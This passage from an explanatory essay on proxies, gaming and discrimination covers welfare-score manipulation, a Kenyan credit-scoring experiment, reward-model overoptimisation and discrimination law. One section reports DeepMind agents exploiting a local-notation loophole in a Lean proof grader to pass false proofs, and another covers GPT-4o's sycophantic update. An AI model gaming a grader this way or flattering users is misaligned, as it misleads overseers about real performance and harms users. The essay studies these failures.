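The recorded scores mostly matched what the formula gives for the recorded answers, so in most places somebody had altered the answers and not the final score. About 415,000 people belonged to families whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of other families interviewed in the same municipality and month. Of these people, 97 per cent scored below the cut-off, compared with about half in the 1993 survey. In one municipality, officials recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31. Searching for similar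 answers would miss anyone who changed one answer on an otherwise accurate form, so the true number of false records is probably higher.

Before officials knew the formula, they had used the system differently, with interviews rising sharply before mayoral elections at a time when many residents believed that an interview was enough to qualify them. After they learned the formula, the jump at 47 was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close. A one standard deviation increase in the closeness of the election was associated with a 0.18 standard deviation increase in the jump. This suggests that politicians lowered scores to win votes, though the correlation alone cannot prove it. Households can also lower their scores without help from politicians. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found a similar cluster at the threshold of a welfare programme in Georgia and attribute it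 to the households.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports that the manipulation in Colombia amounted to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget. It also mentions an experiment in Indonesia, where adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16 per cent in a later survey.

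The Colombian evidence shows that the score became a worse measure of poverty, but poverty did not rise or fall because of it. The benefits presumably reached fewer of the people they were meant for, but measuring that loss would require knowing the true circumstances of the people whose answers someone had changed. The changed answers also create a problem for researchers, who often evaluate a benefit by comparing people just below a cut-off with people just above it, on the assumption that they are otherwise alike. In Colombia after 1997, some people were just below the cut-off because someone had changed their answers.

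### Paying Kenyans to look rich

The same three economists measured gaming directly in a field experiment, described in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025). In Kenya many people borrow through apps that judge their creditworthiness by how they use their phones. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so they paid people for resembling a certain type of phone user.

Researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of their phone use. In control weeks, everyone who uploaded their data got the same payment. In other weeks, the researchers paid for a single behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. In the last stage, they offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as having a high income or some other characteristic, such as high intelligence.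 Some participants saw only the offer, while others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn by changing their calls and texts.

The experiment compared two kinds of formula. The standard one used the features that best predicted the characteristic in control weeks. The robust one also accounted for how easily people could change each feature. The table shows the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them given their true characteristics, averaged over all the characteristics tested.

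| Condition | Standard formula | Robust formula |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, no reward | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward offered, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward offered, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard formula raised its error by 23 per cent. When the robust formula was disclosed instead, its error was 9 per cent above that of the hidden standard formula. The robust formula did slightly worse in the control weeks because it gives less weight to some informative features that are easy to fake.

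The hidden formulas' errors stayed close to those of the control weeks. Participants had as much to gain from gaming these formulas as the visible ones, but they did not know how. When they could not see the formula, their behaviour moved in the rewarded direction only 39 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent when they could. This supports the argument for secrecy, at least over a few weeks and against ordinary users. Björkegren and colleagues recount a press report of a fraudster who studied a lender's decisions for months with 30 SIM cards, worked out its rules, and took $30,000 in a day.

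The results for single characteristics are much less certain. For income, the robust formula's advantage under disclosure was 19 cents, which could easily be due to chance. Phone use explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in income, so even without gaming, the app did little better than paying everyone the same amount.

Nobody's income changed because they made more calls, so this experiment, too, shows a wider gap and not a fall in the target.

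### How the robust formula works

The researchers assumed that each further change in behaviour costs more effort than the last. If a formula pays $\beta$ cents per text, and sending $a$ extra texts costs a person $\tfrac{1}{2}ca^2$ cents' worth of effort, the person gains most by sending

$$a = \frac{\beta}{c}$$

extra texts. The weeks with payments for single behaviours gave estimates of $c$, which came to about 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. A formula that pays one cent for either would therefore attract about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra calls.

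Gaming makes the estimates less accurate because some people find it easier than others. Participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th, so the number of texts came to reflect skill at gaming as well as income. The robust formula uses weights that minimise the error remaining after people respond to them. For income, it cut the deduction for each text sent from 0.40 cents to 0.11 and dropped texts received, but lowered the payment for outgoing calls only from 0.63 cents to 0.54.

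The model of behaviour predicted that disclosure would raise the standard formula's error to $7.78, but the actual figure was $4.64. Its prediction for the robust formula, $4.02, was close to the actual $4.13.

Companies usually deal with gaming by retraining on recent data. In a simulation designed to make gaming severe, the standard formula's mean squared error rose from 0.25 in the training data to about 4,200 once people responded to it, and retraining alternated between two bad formulas. The robust formula's error was 6.9. In simulations based on the Kenyan estimates, however, about four rounds of retraining did nearly as well as the robust formula, although further rounds made the results worse.

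Gaming can make a proxy more accurate. If a welfare programme rewards a tedious activity, and the poorest applicants are the most willing to spend time on it, the extra activity helps to identify them. The 2020 version of the paper includes a simulation of this kind, in which manipulation improved even the standard formula's predictions.

### Reward models and the gold score

Developers of chatbots want answers that people approve of, but they cannot ask a person to judge each of the millions of answers that a model produces in training. They collect a smaller number of comparisons, in which someone reads two answers and picks the better one, and train a reward model to predict the choices. A reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and usually treats the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

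$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

so that equal scores mean an even chance. The reward model's score is a proxy for human approval, and developers then optimise it. They can have the chatbot write $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-$n$. Or they can use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot so that it produces high-scoring answers in the first place.

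In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens when a model is optimised too far against a proxy. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, which they called the gold reward, as the target. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this gold model, trained smaller reward models on most of the labels, and optimised a chatbot against the smaller models. Because the gold model could score any answer, they could track the gold reward throughout the optimisation.

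As optimisation increased, the proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell.

The researchers measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $K$, which expresses how far the chatbot's answers have moved from those it gave originally. For best-of-$n$,

$$K = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

so choosing from 10 answers gives a $K$ of 1.4, and choosing from 1,000 gives 5.9. Writing $d$ for the square root of $K$, they found that the gold score followed

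$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. With the made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, it would peak at 1 when the chatbot chose from about 150 answers, and would drop to 0.75 if it chose from 22,000. The researchers settled on this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000, and it still held. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve.

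Independent, normally distributed noise cannot explain the fall, as the example of the company that hired by interview showed. Either the proxy's errors had heavier tails than a normal distribution, or the smaller models gave higher scores for features that did not raise the gold model's score.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, however, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation than a smaller one because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same $K$. Developers often penalise a chatbot for moving away from its original answers. In this experiment, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance.

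This is direct evidence that the target fell, although the target was itself a model's output. It shows that a small model's imitation of a large one breaks down under optimisation pressure. Human approval might not fall at the same point.

### What later experiments add

The 2022 paper gave no clean rule for how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They model each possible answer as having a gold score drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove that the average gain in gold score cannot exceed either of two ceilings:

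$$\sigma\sqrt{2K} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1 + 2pM)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question.

The left-hand bound limits what any chatbot can gain by moving a distance $K$ from its original answers. The right-hand bound comes from the data. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the question. The comparisons contain no information about any other answer, so on average a developer cannot do better than the best of those $2pM$. The best of a set of draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the set grows.

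Further optimisation stops helping once $K$ exceeds $\ln(1 + 2pM)$. This threshold is 9.9 with 10,000 relevant comparisons and 12.2 with 100,000, so ten times as much data raises the highest possible gain by only 11 per cent. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the extra data lets the developer usefully choose from at most about ten times as many answers.

Real answers are not independent draws, so Aouad and colleagues tested the rule in an updated version of the 2022 experiment. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 billion to 4 billion. Their largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons, drawn from 600 answers to each of 1,000 questions. A curve based on the square root of $\ln M$ explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the gain. The result held for proxies of different sizes, noisy labels and two optimisation methods.

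This work confirms the early rise that the 2022 experiment found and explains where it has to stop. It explains less about the fall, because the two ceilings allow the gold score to level off without dropping. Aouad and colleagues also review research from the years between, which found a similar rise and fall when developers train a chatbot directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. Combining several reward models or scoring doubtful answers cautiously can reduce the damage.

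### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's GPT‑4o update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after an answer. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the new signal contained information about quality. But people also tend to like an answer that praises them, and a thumbs-up records how they feel at that moment. In its first statement, *Sycophancy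 in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that the company's offline evaluations missed the problem, but some testers, whose instructions concerned tone and style, felt that the model was slightly off. The company went ahead because A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare their reactions, had gone well. Those tests relied on the same kind of evidence as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they were likely to share the same flaw, as do risk scores that are all built on arrests.

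The target probably fell in this case, if the target is what serves users over time. The evidence is users' complaints and the company's own later judgement. Nobody has published an experiment that varied only the thumbs signal, so the size of its contribution is unknown.

### Engagement and what users say they want

Social media companies earn most of their money from advertising, as ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) explains, so they have a reason to rank posts by the engagement (clicks, shares and likes) they expect each to get. Engagement is also a proxy for what users want to see, on the theory that people choose what they like.

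Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested that theory on Twitter. They compared the posts Twitter's engagement algorithm chose for users with those the same users would have seen in reverse-chronological order, and asked the users about both. They registered their analysis plan in advance so that they could not pick the most striking result afterwards. The algorithm showed people more emotional posts and more posts hostile to the other political side. Users said such posts made them feel worse about that side.

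Milli and colleagues also found that users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm chose. Ranking by engagement made relations between political groups worse. This harm resembles the one in the theory's example of a recommendation site, where the system sacrificed qualities that its proxy left out. The study compares two ways of ranking at one level of optimisation, so it cannot show whether satisfaction would keep falling as an algorithm pushed engagement higher.

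Users' stated preferences are also an imperfect measure, since people may claim more high-minded tastes than they have. When the researchers ranked posts by stated preference instead, users saw less angry, partisan and hostile content, but this may have reinforced echo chambers, in which people see mainly their own side's views.

A later experiment suggests that a platform can correct some of this without becoming less enjoyable. Northwestern University (2026) describes how researchers compared an engagement feed, a chronological feed and a feed they designed to limit the influence of extreme users. Their feed gave lower priority to people who post constantly and to posts likely to be toxic, and higher priority to posts likely to lead to constructive discussion. The team analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The new feed reduced exposure to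 toxic content, and participants enjoyed the platform as much as before.

### AI agents that passed a check without doing the task

AI agents can also raise a score by exploiting a fault in the program that calculates it, a practice researchers call reward hacking. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case from 2026. The agents had to prove mathematical statements in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. An automatic grader judged each attempt, and the platform added the proofs it accepted to a library that all the agents could read.

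The grader rejected any proof that contained one of four forbidden commands. The list did not include the command for local notation, which changes what a symbol means. One agent discovered that it could use this command to turn an unproved conjecture into a statement that was trivially true. The text of the theorem stayed the same, so the grader accepted the proof. Other agents found the fraudulent proofs when they looked in the library for examples of good technique.

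According to the technology site tbreak, the agents in the first run had solved 37 problems honestly when the exploit appeared, and they then "solved" the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. The success rate recorded by the grader rose from 52 to 100 per cent, while the true rate stayed at 52.

The agents' honest proofs remained valid, so the gap between the proxy and true performance widened without true performance falling. The gap may still have done harm, because an agent that believes a problem is solved has no reason to keep working on it. The case also shows that a proxy can fail suddenly. The grader's verdicts were right for the first 37 problems, and a developer who checked a sample of those proofs by hand would have found nothing wrong.

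About 24 per cent of the agents objected to the cheating. They audited false proofs, warned other agents, filed complaints and proposed stricter checks. None of this stopped the exploit, because the platform gave them no way to enforce a complaint.

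## How measurement error differs from discrimination and prejudice

The false proofs that fooled DeepMind's grader were errors, but they harmed no particular group. When an error falls more heavily on one group, the system may be both inaccurate and discriminatory, though people often ask which of the two it is.

It is better to ask separately whether the estimate is wrong about the target, whether it wrongly disadvantages a group, and whether anyone holds a hostile or unfounded belief about that group. As these cases show, the answer can be yes to one question and no to another.

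| Case | Estimate wrong about the target? | Group wrongly disadvantaged? | Prejudice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payroll system rounds every worker's shift down to the nearest quarter of an hour | Yes | No | No |
| A pulse oximeter misses more cases of low oxygen in patients with dark skin | Yes | Yes | No sign of it |
| A landlord's software correctly infers applicants' religion from their names, and the landlord turns away Muslims | No | Yes | Yes |
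| An insurer charges young men more for car insurance because they have more accidents | No, on average | Yes, in EU law | No |
| A manager thinks women can't program, but has to hire the top scorer on a valid, anonymous test | No | No | Yes |

EU law once let insurers charge men and women different premiums if accurate statistics supported the difference. In 2011, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer group Test-Achats, the European Court of Justice struck down this provision because it was an open-ended exception to equal treatment. The court did not dispute that sex helps to predict claims.

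Whether a disadvantage is wrongful depends on a moral or legal standard, as Danks and London argue about bias in general. Robodebt fell hardest on people with irregular earnings. It wronged them by any ordinary standard, but irregular earnings are not a protected characteristic, so they had no claim under discrimination law on that ground alone.

Prejudice is an attitude that people hold. A model has no hostility towards anyone, but the people who chose its label may have, and so may the people whose past decisions appear in its data. Investigators can seldom tell from the scores whether any of these people were prejudiced, so they usually need documents or testimony.

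### Four kinds of discrimination in economics

Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) treats prejudice as a taste that people will pay to indulge. Suppose workers from two groups each cost £20 an hour, and an employer dislikes one group enough to act as if its members cost £23. The employer will turn away a worker from that group who produces £22 an hour and hire someone from the other group who produces £21. The employer has estimated both workers' output correctly but gives up £1 an hour in profit. Becker argued that competition puts pressure on such employers, because a rival without the taste can hire the better worker.

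Statistical discrimination does not require dislike of a group. Edmund Phelps showed in 1972 that an employer with noisy information about applicants can gain by giving some weight to the average of each applicant's group, as the hospital did with older and younger patients. Around the same time, Kenneth Arrow added that employers' beliefs about a group can be self-fulfilling. Suppose training costs a worker £4,000 and promotion is worth £10,000. If employers promote 80 per cent of trained workers from one group, training is worth an expected £8,000 to those workers, so they will pay for it. If employers promote only 30 per cent of trained workers from the other group, training is worth an expected £3,000, so its members don't train. Employers then correctly observe that few people in the second group are trained.

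The beliefs can also be plain wrong. Bohren, Haggag, Imas and Pope, in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, point out that economists have often assumed accurate beliefs and so mistaken ignorance for dislike. Suppose an employer's test has a reliability of 0.8 and applicants' average ability is 5, so that an applicant who scores 10 has an expected ability of 9. The employer treats one group's applicants with that score as if they were worth 8.6. There are at least three possible reasons:

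- The employer dislikes the group and marks its members down by 0.4.
- The group's average ability really is 3, which gives $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 3 = 8.6$.
- The group's average is 5, but the employer thinks it is 3.

If two employers make the same decision, one because of a mistaken belief about a group's average and the other out of dislike for the group, accurate information would change only the first employer's decision.

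A model trained on a bad label can spread a mistaken belief of this kind without any prejudice. An official who trusts a score that understates one group's need will underestimate that need in good faith. The official's belief becomes prejudice, in the sense used here, if the official keeps it after seeing good evidence against it.

In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas study neutral rules that pass on earlier unequal treatment. They define direct discrimination as a difference in treatment between people from different groups who otherwise look the same to the decision-maker, and total discrimination as a difference in treatment between people from different groups who are equally qualified. Systemic discrimination is the difference between the two.

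Suppose a firm's women and men are equally able, but past managers gave men the better projects, so a woman's record is on average one point lower than that of an equally able man. The firm pays a bonus of £1,000 for each point and then deducts £500 from each woman's bonus. A woman therefore gets £500 less than a man with the same record, which is direct discrimination. She gets on average £1,500 less than a man with the same ability. The other £1,000 is systemic discrimination, and it would remain if the firm dropped the deduction.

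By this accounting, all the discrimination in the health-cost algorithm was systemic. The software did not use race, so it gave identical scores to Black and white patients with identical claims records. The racial difference in scores appeared only when comparing patients who were equally ill.

Systemic discrimination need not involve measurement error. If the men also learned more from the better projects, they now have more skill and their records are accurate. Comparing people with equal skill today would then show no systemic discrimination, but comparing people who were equally able when they joined the firm would show it. Researchers therefore have to say which kind of qualification they hold equal, a choice that is partly moral.

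### The view that a bad label is a technical fault

Many engineers would say that the health-cost algorithm had a bad label and that the right response was to replace it. There are good reasons for this view. In the audit, changing the label alone nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected. Nobody had to prove intent or agree on a definition of fairness, and the change also served the hospital's goal of finding its sickest patients.

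Accusations might have made this harder. A company that expects an audit to lead to a lawsuit has a reason not to run one, and a stronger reason to keep outsiders away from its data. The manufacturer in this case repeated the analysis on its own national records, which it might not have done if a hostile lawyer had asked.

Whether the label was a fault depends on the system's purpose. Total cost is the right label for an insurer forecasting next year's budget, but a poor proxy for a programme meant to help the sickest patients. The choice between those purposes is not technical, and a manager who said that the aim had always been to save money could deny that the label was a fault.

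Even that manager should not have chosen total costs. Extra nursing can save money only by preventing avoidable costs, and the researchers' model of avoidable costs also selected more Black patients.

Correcting the label also does not help the patients whom the old scores passed over, or settle who should have checked the label before hospitals relied on it.

### The view that keeping a harmful proxy is discrimination

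Another view is that an organisation discriminates if it keeps a proxy that it knows disadvantages a group, whatever its intentions. A patient who misses out on care because nobody checked the scores is as badly off as one who misses out because of hostility. Intent is hard to prove even for human decisions, and a rule limited to hostile intent would cover hardly any automated ones. The organisation chose the proxy, holds the data and is able to test alternatives, while most patients don't know that they have a score. If it keeps the old proxy after learning of another that works about as well, it is accepting the harm.

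This view fits the health-cost case better after the audit than before it. Nothing in the published study suggests that the manufacturer knew about the gap before the audit, and it helped develop a replacement once it found out. But if blame depends on knowledge, a company can avoid blame by never checking for errors. The view therefore needs to include a duty to check, at least for systems that affect people's health or liberty.

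It also needs a limit, because almost any proxy puts some group at a disadvantage, even if its only fault is random error, as with the hospital questionnaire. The size of the gap counts against the cost label, and so does the availability of better labels in records the hospital already had. If a hospital had no better label and its doctors would choose patients less well without the score, it could defend keeping a flawed score while it looked for a better one.

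### The view that error and discrimination form one causal chain

A third group of critics thinks that describing the problem as measurement error leaves out the causes of the spending gap. Hospitals spent less on Black patients for reasons that may include how doctors treated them. Distrust of doctors also has a history. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service studied Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, and left them untreated even after penicillin became available. Poverty, which makes it harder to get to appointments, partly reflects past exclusion from jobs and housing. In these critics' view, the spending data were an accurate record of unequal treatment, and the algorithm continued it.

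If unequal care produced the error in the cost label, other labels from the same health system, including diagnoses, should also contain some of that error. People who take the technical view tend to miss this practical consequence.

No one knows how much of the spending gap comes from discrimination, and other differential errors have different causes. Skin pigment changes the light that reaches a pulse oximeter's sensor whether or not anyone is prejudiced, although manufacturers might have noticed the error sooner if they had tested on more people with dark skin. Calling every differential error discrimination would assume a cause that has to be shown.

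The right remedy depends on the cause. If doctors undertreat Black patients, a better label will get more of those patients into the programme but will not improve care for patients outside it. If the main obstacle is transport, the hospital could help patients more by running a minibus than by adopting a new model.

Supporters of these views disagree less than they suggest. They all favour changing the label in this case, but they disagree about whether anyone is to blame and whether a new label is enough. The audit showed that the scores mismeasured need and that this put Black patients at a disadvantage. It did not examine what anyone at the manufacturer believed.

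### Distorted data and real differences

A gap between groups in the data can come from how people collected the data or from a real difference between the groups. *Bias In, Bias Out* (Mayson, 2019) applies this distinction to predictions of crime and compares prediction to a mirror. If police arrested Black people more often in the past, an accurate model of arrests will predict more arrests of Black people in the future. The gap in arrests may reflect unequal law enforcement, unequal rates of offending, or both.

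Suppose police re-arrest 12 per cent of one group and 6 per cent of another. Perhaps 24 per cent of both groups reoffended, and the police caught half of the reoffenders in the first group and a quarter in the second. Or perhaps the police caught half in both, and 24 per cent of the first group reoffended but only 12 per cent of the second. The arrest records would be identical in both cases. If the first explanation is right, a model that rates the first group as twice as risky is wrong about reoffending. If the second is right, the model has the ratio right, and a developer who equalised the scores would introduce an error.

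Mayson concludes that developers should not adjust a model to match unknown offending rates, because the result would reflect neither the data nor any demonstrable reality. But leaving the scores unadjusted also requires assuming that police are equally likely to catch reoffenders in both groups. A sensitivity analysis can show how much the results depend on that assumption.

Her more radical proposal avoids this problem. She argues that if serious crime is the risk that matters and no data fairly represent it, courts have no basis for predicting it and should not predict "any arrest" instead just because arrests are easier to count. She also opposes returning the task to judges' intuition, since judges learn from the same unequal past and their predictions are harder to inspect.

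Even if the data are sound, a real difference in risk does not determine how people should be treated. Mayson argues that the authorities should respond to high risk with support instead of restraint whenever they can. A score that overstates someone's risk may lead to jail under a policy of restraint, but to an unneeded place on a job scheme under a policy of support. Under a policy of support, errors mainly harm people whose need the score understates, as in the health programme.

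In the health-cost case, Black patients were sicker on average, but most of that difference did not appear in the cost data.

### What the law asks

Britain's Equality Act 2010 and the EU's equality directives distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. American law draws a similar but not identical distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact. The table outlines the rules for employment, where they are most developed.

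| Type of claim | What the claimant has to show | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discrimination (UK, EU) | Worse treatment because of a protected characteristic | Very limited: a genuine job requirement or, for age, a proportionate reason |
| Indirect discrimination (UK, EU) | A neutral rule that puts their group at a particular disadvantage | The rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim |
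| Disparate treatment (US) | Intentional worse treatment because of a protected characteristic | A genuine job requirement, but never for race |
| Disparate impact (US) | A particular practice that causes unequal outcomes | The practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity |

The accuracy of a generalisation is a weak defence for treating people differently by race or sex. In 2001 British immigration officers at Prague airport questioned Roma travellers more closely than others because Roma were much more likely to claim asylum. The House of Lords ruled in 2004 that this was direct discrimination even if the generalisation was true. The US Supreme Court had ruled similarly in 1978 in a case about a Los Angeles city department that made women pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The court held that an individual woman should not have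 to pay more because of an average that might not apply to her.

Direct discrimination in British law does not require a bad motive, and it can involve a proxy. In 1985 a council swimming pool used state pension age as a proxy for low income and let people in free once they reached it. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so she swam free and he paid 75p. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination because pension age itself depended on sex. Most proxies in automated systems match a protected characteristic less exactly, so claims about them usually have to be for indirect discrimination.

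Indirect discrimination suits such claims because the claimant need not know why the disparity occurs. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic-minority civil servants passed a promotion test at about 40 per cent of the rate of white candidates, and nobody could explain why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain it, only to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered that disadvantage themselves. The employer could then try to justify the test. The same reasoning would help people challenge a model that even its makers do not fully understand.

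Accuracy matters when an organisation has to justify its rule. It must show that the rule serves a real need and that a less harmful rule would not meet that need. If its stated aim is to find the patients who need most help, evidence that the score predicts costs will not be enough, and a better label, if one exists, would count heavily against the organisation. British courts do not accept saving money, on its own, as a legitimate aim.

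### Disparate impact in American law

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), essentially a case about a bad proxy. The company required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded more Black than white workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent.

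In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. A worker bringing a claim must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. Even if the employer does so, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative that would reduce the disparity. If the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the worker may challenge the whole process, which could matter for a model with hundreds of inputs.

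Federal guidelines from 1978 explicitly link discrimination to measurement. They treat a selection test with an unequal effect as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, usually by gathering evidence that it predicts or reflects job performance.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) rejects that approach. The office, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they can make employers liable for unequal effects regardless of their likely intent. Its opinion would let employers defend a practice by showing that it rationally serves a valid business purpose, and would presume that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related. Under that standard, an employer could easily defend using a proxy that correlates modestly with performance.

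The Office of Legal Counsel's main argument is that fear of disparate-impact liability pushes employers into decisions like New Haven's in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in the Connecticut city did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court ruled that this was itself unlawful race discrimination, since the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim.

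The worry is reasonable, but *Ricci* shows that the law already punished an employer who overreacted. An employer can respond to a disparity by checking whether the exam measures what the job requires, which is different from discarding the results because of who passed. Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue in a reply to the opinion that it misdescribes how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute's text and purpose, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026).

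Under the opinion, even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, so an organisation's reason for repairing a proxy matters legally. By that reasoning, an employer who replaces a label because it measures the job badly faces less legal risk than one who makes the same change to hire more people from one group. Employers would benefit from recording the evidence of measurement error before changing anything.

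### Where the American rules stand in late 2026

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible (Orrick, *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act*, 2026). An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so agencies have changed their own rules and what they enforce.

The change goes furthest under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals can sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination, which left federal agencies to enforce rules against disparate impact. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules in December 2025, according to a proposal by the federal housing department to do the same (HUD, 2026). The Transportation Department followed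 in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department in July, according to ABC News' *Education department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from its lending rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The change took effect on 21 July 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). In October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts group of community developers filed the second suit to overturn the new rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

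The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, so mortgage lenders still face such claims under the Act. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) therefore expects the lending rule to matter most for credit cards, personal loans and some car loans. In January 2026, HUD proposed deleting its disparate impact regulations for housing and leaving the question to the courts. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* says this would keep the Act's protections in place but could make them harder to enforce.

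The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted in October 2026 to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening job applicants by criminal record (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Title VII itself has not changed. *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that the June opinion does not end private claims or claims under state law. The National Women's Law Center, which opposes the opinion, adds in *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* that employers who follow it do so at their own risk, because courts still apply the existing law. Some states are moving in the opposite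 direction, including New Jersey, which has adopted its own disparate-impact rule. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports that mortgage lenders have asked a federal court to strike down the rule, arguing that it pushes them towards race-conscious decisions.

Private lawsuits are a poor substitute for agency enforcement in cases involving software. Applicants seldom know that a model scored them, let alone which label its developers trained it to predict, while an agency can demand the records.

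A case against an algorithm like the health-cost one would now be hard to bring under federal law. Title VII does not cover patients, and in July 2026 HHS, the federal health department, ended disparate-impact liability under its Title VI rules. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent, but the choice of cost as a label is little evidence of it. A separate 2024 rule, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, prohibits hospitals from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", as McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections* explains. A court struck down the rule's gender identity provisions in 2025, but a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest remains in force.

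That rule also requires hospitals to look for tools that use race or another protected characteristic as an input. The cost algorithm used age and sex but not race. It is uncertain whether the rule forbids a tool with an unequal racial effect but no discriminatory purpose, because Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI.

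## Tests for telling error, discrimination and prejudice apart

The Section 1557 rule requires hospitals to look for tools that use race as an input. A hospital can test a tool by entering the same patient's record twice, once listing the patient as white and once as Black. If the scores differ, the tool uses race.

### Changing only the group signal

Researchers test human decision-makers in the same way. For an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago about 5,000 invented CVs, with names assigned at random. CVs with names like Emily and Greg drew about 50 per cent more calls than those with names like Lakisha and Jamal. Because the names were unrelated to the qualifications, the names must have caused the gap. But a name can suggest social class as well as race, so some employers may have been reacting to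 class.

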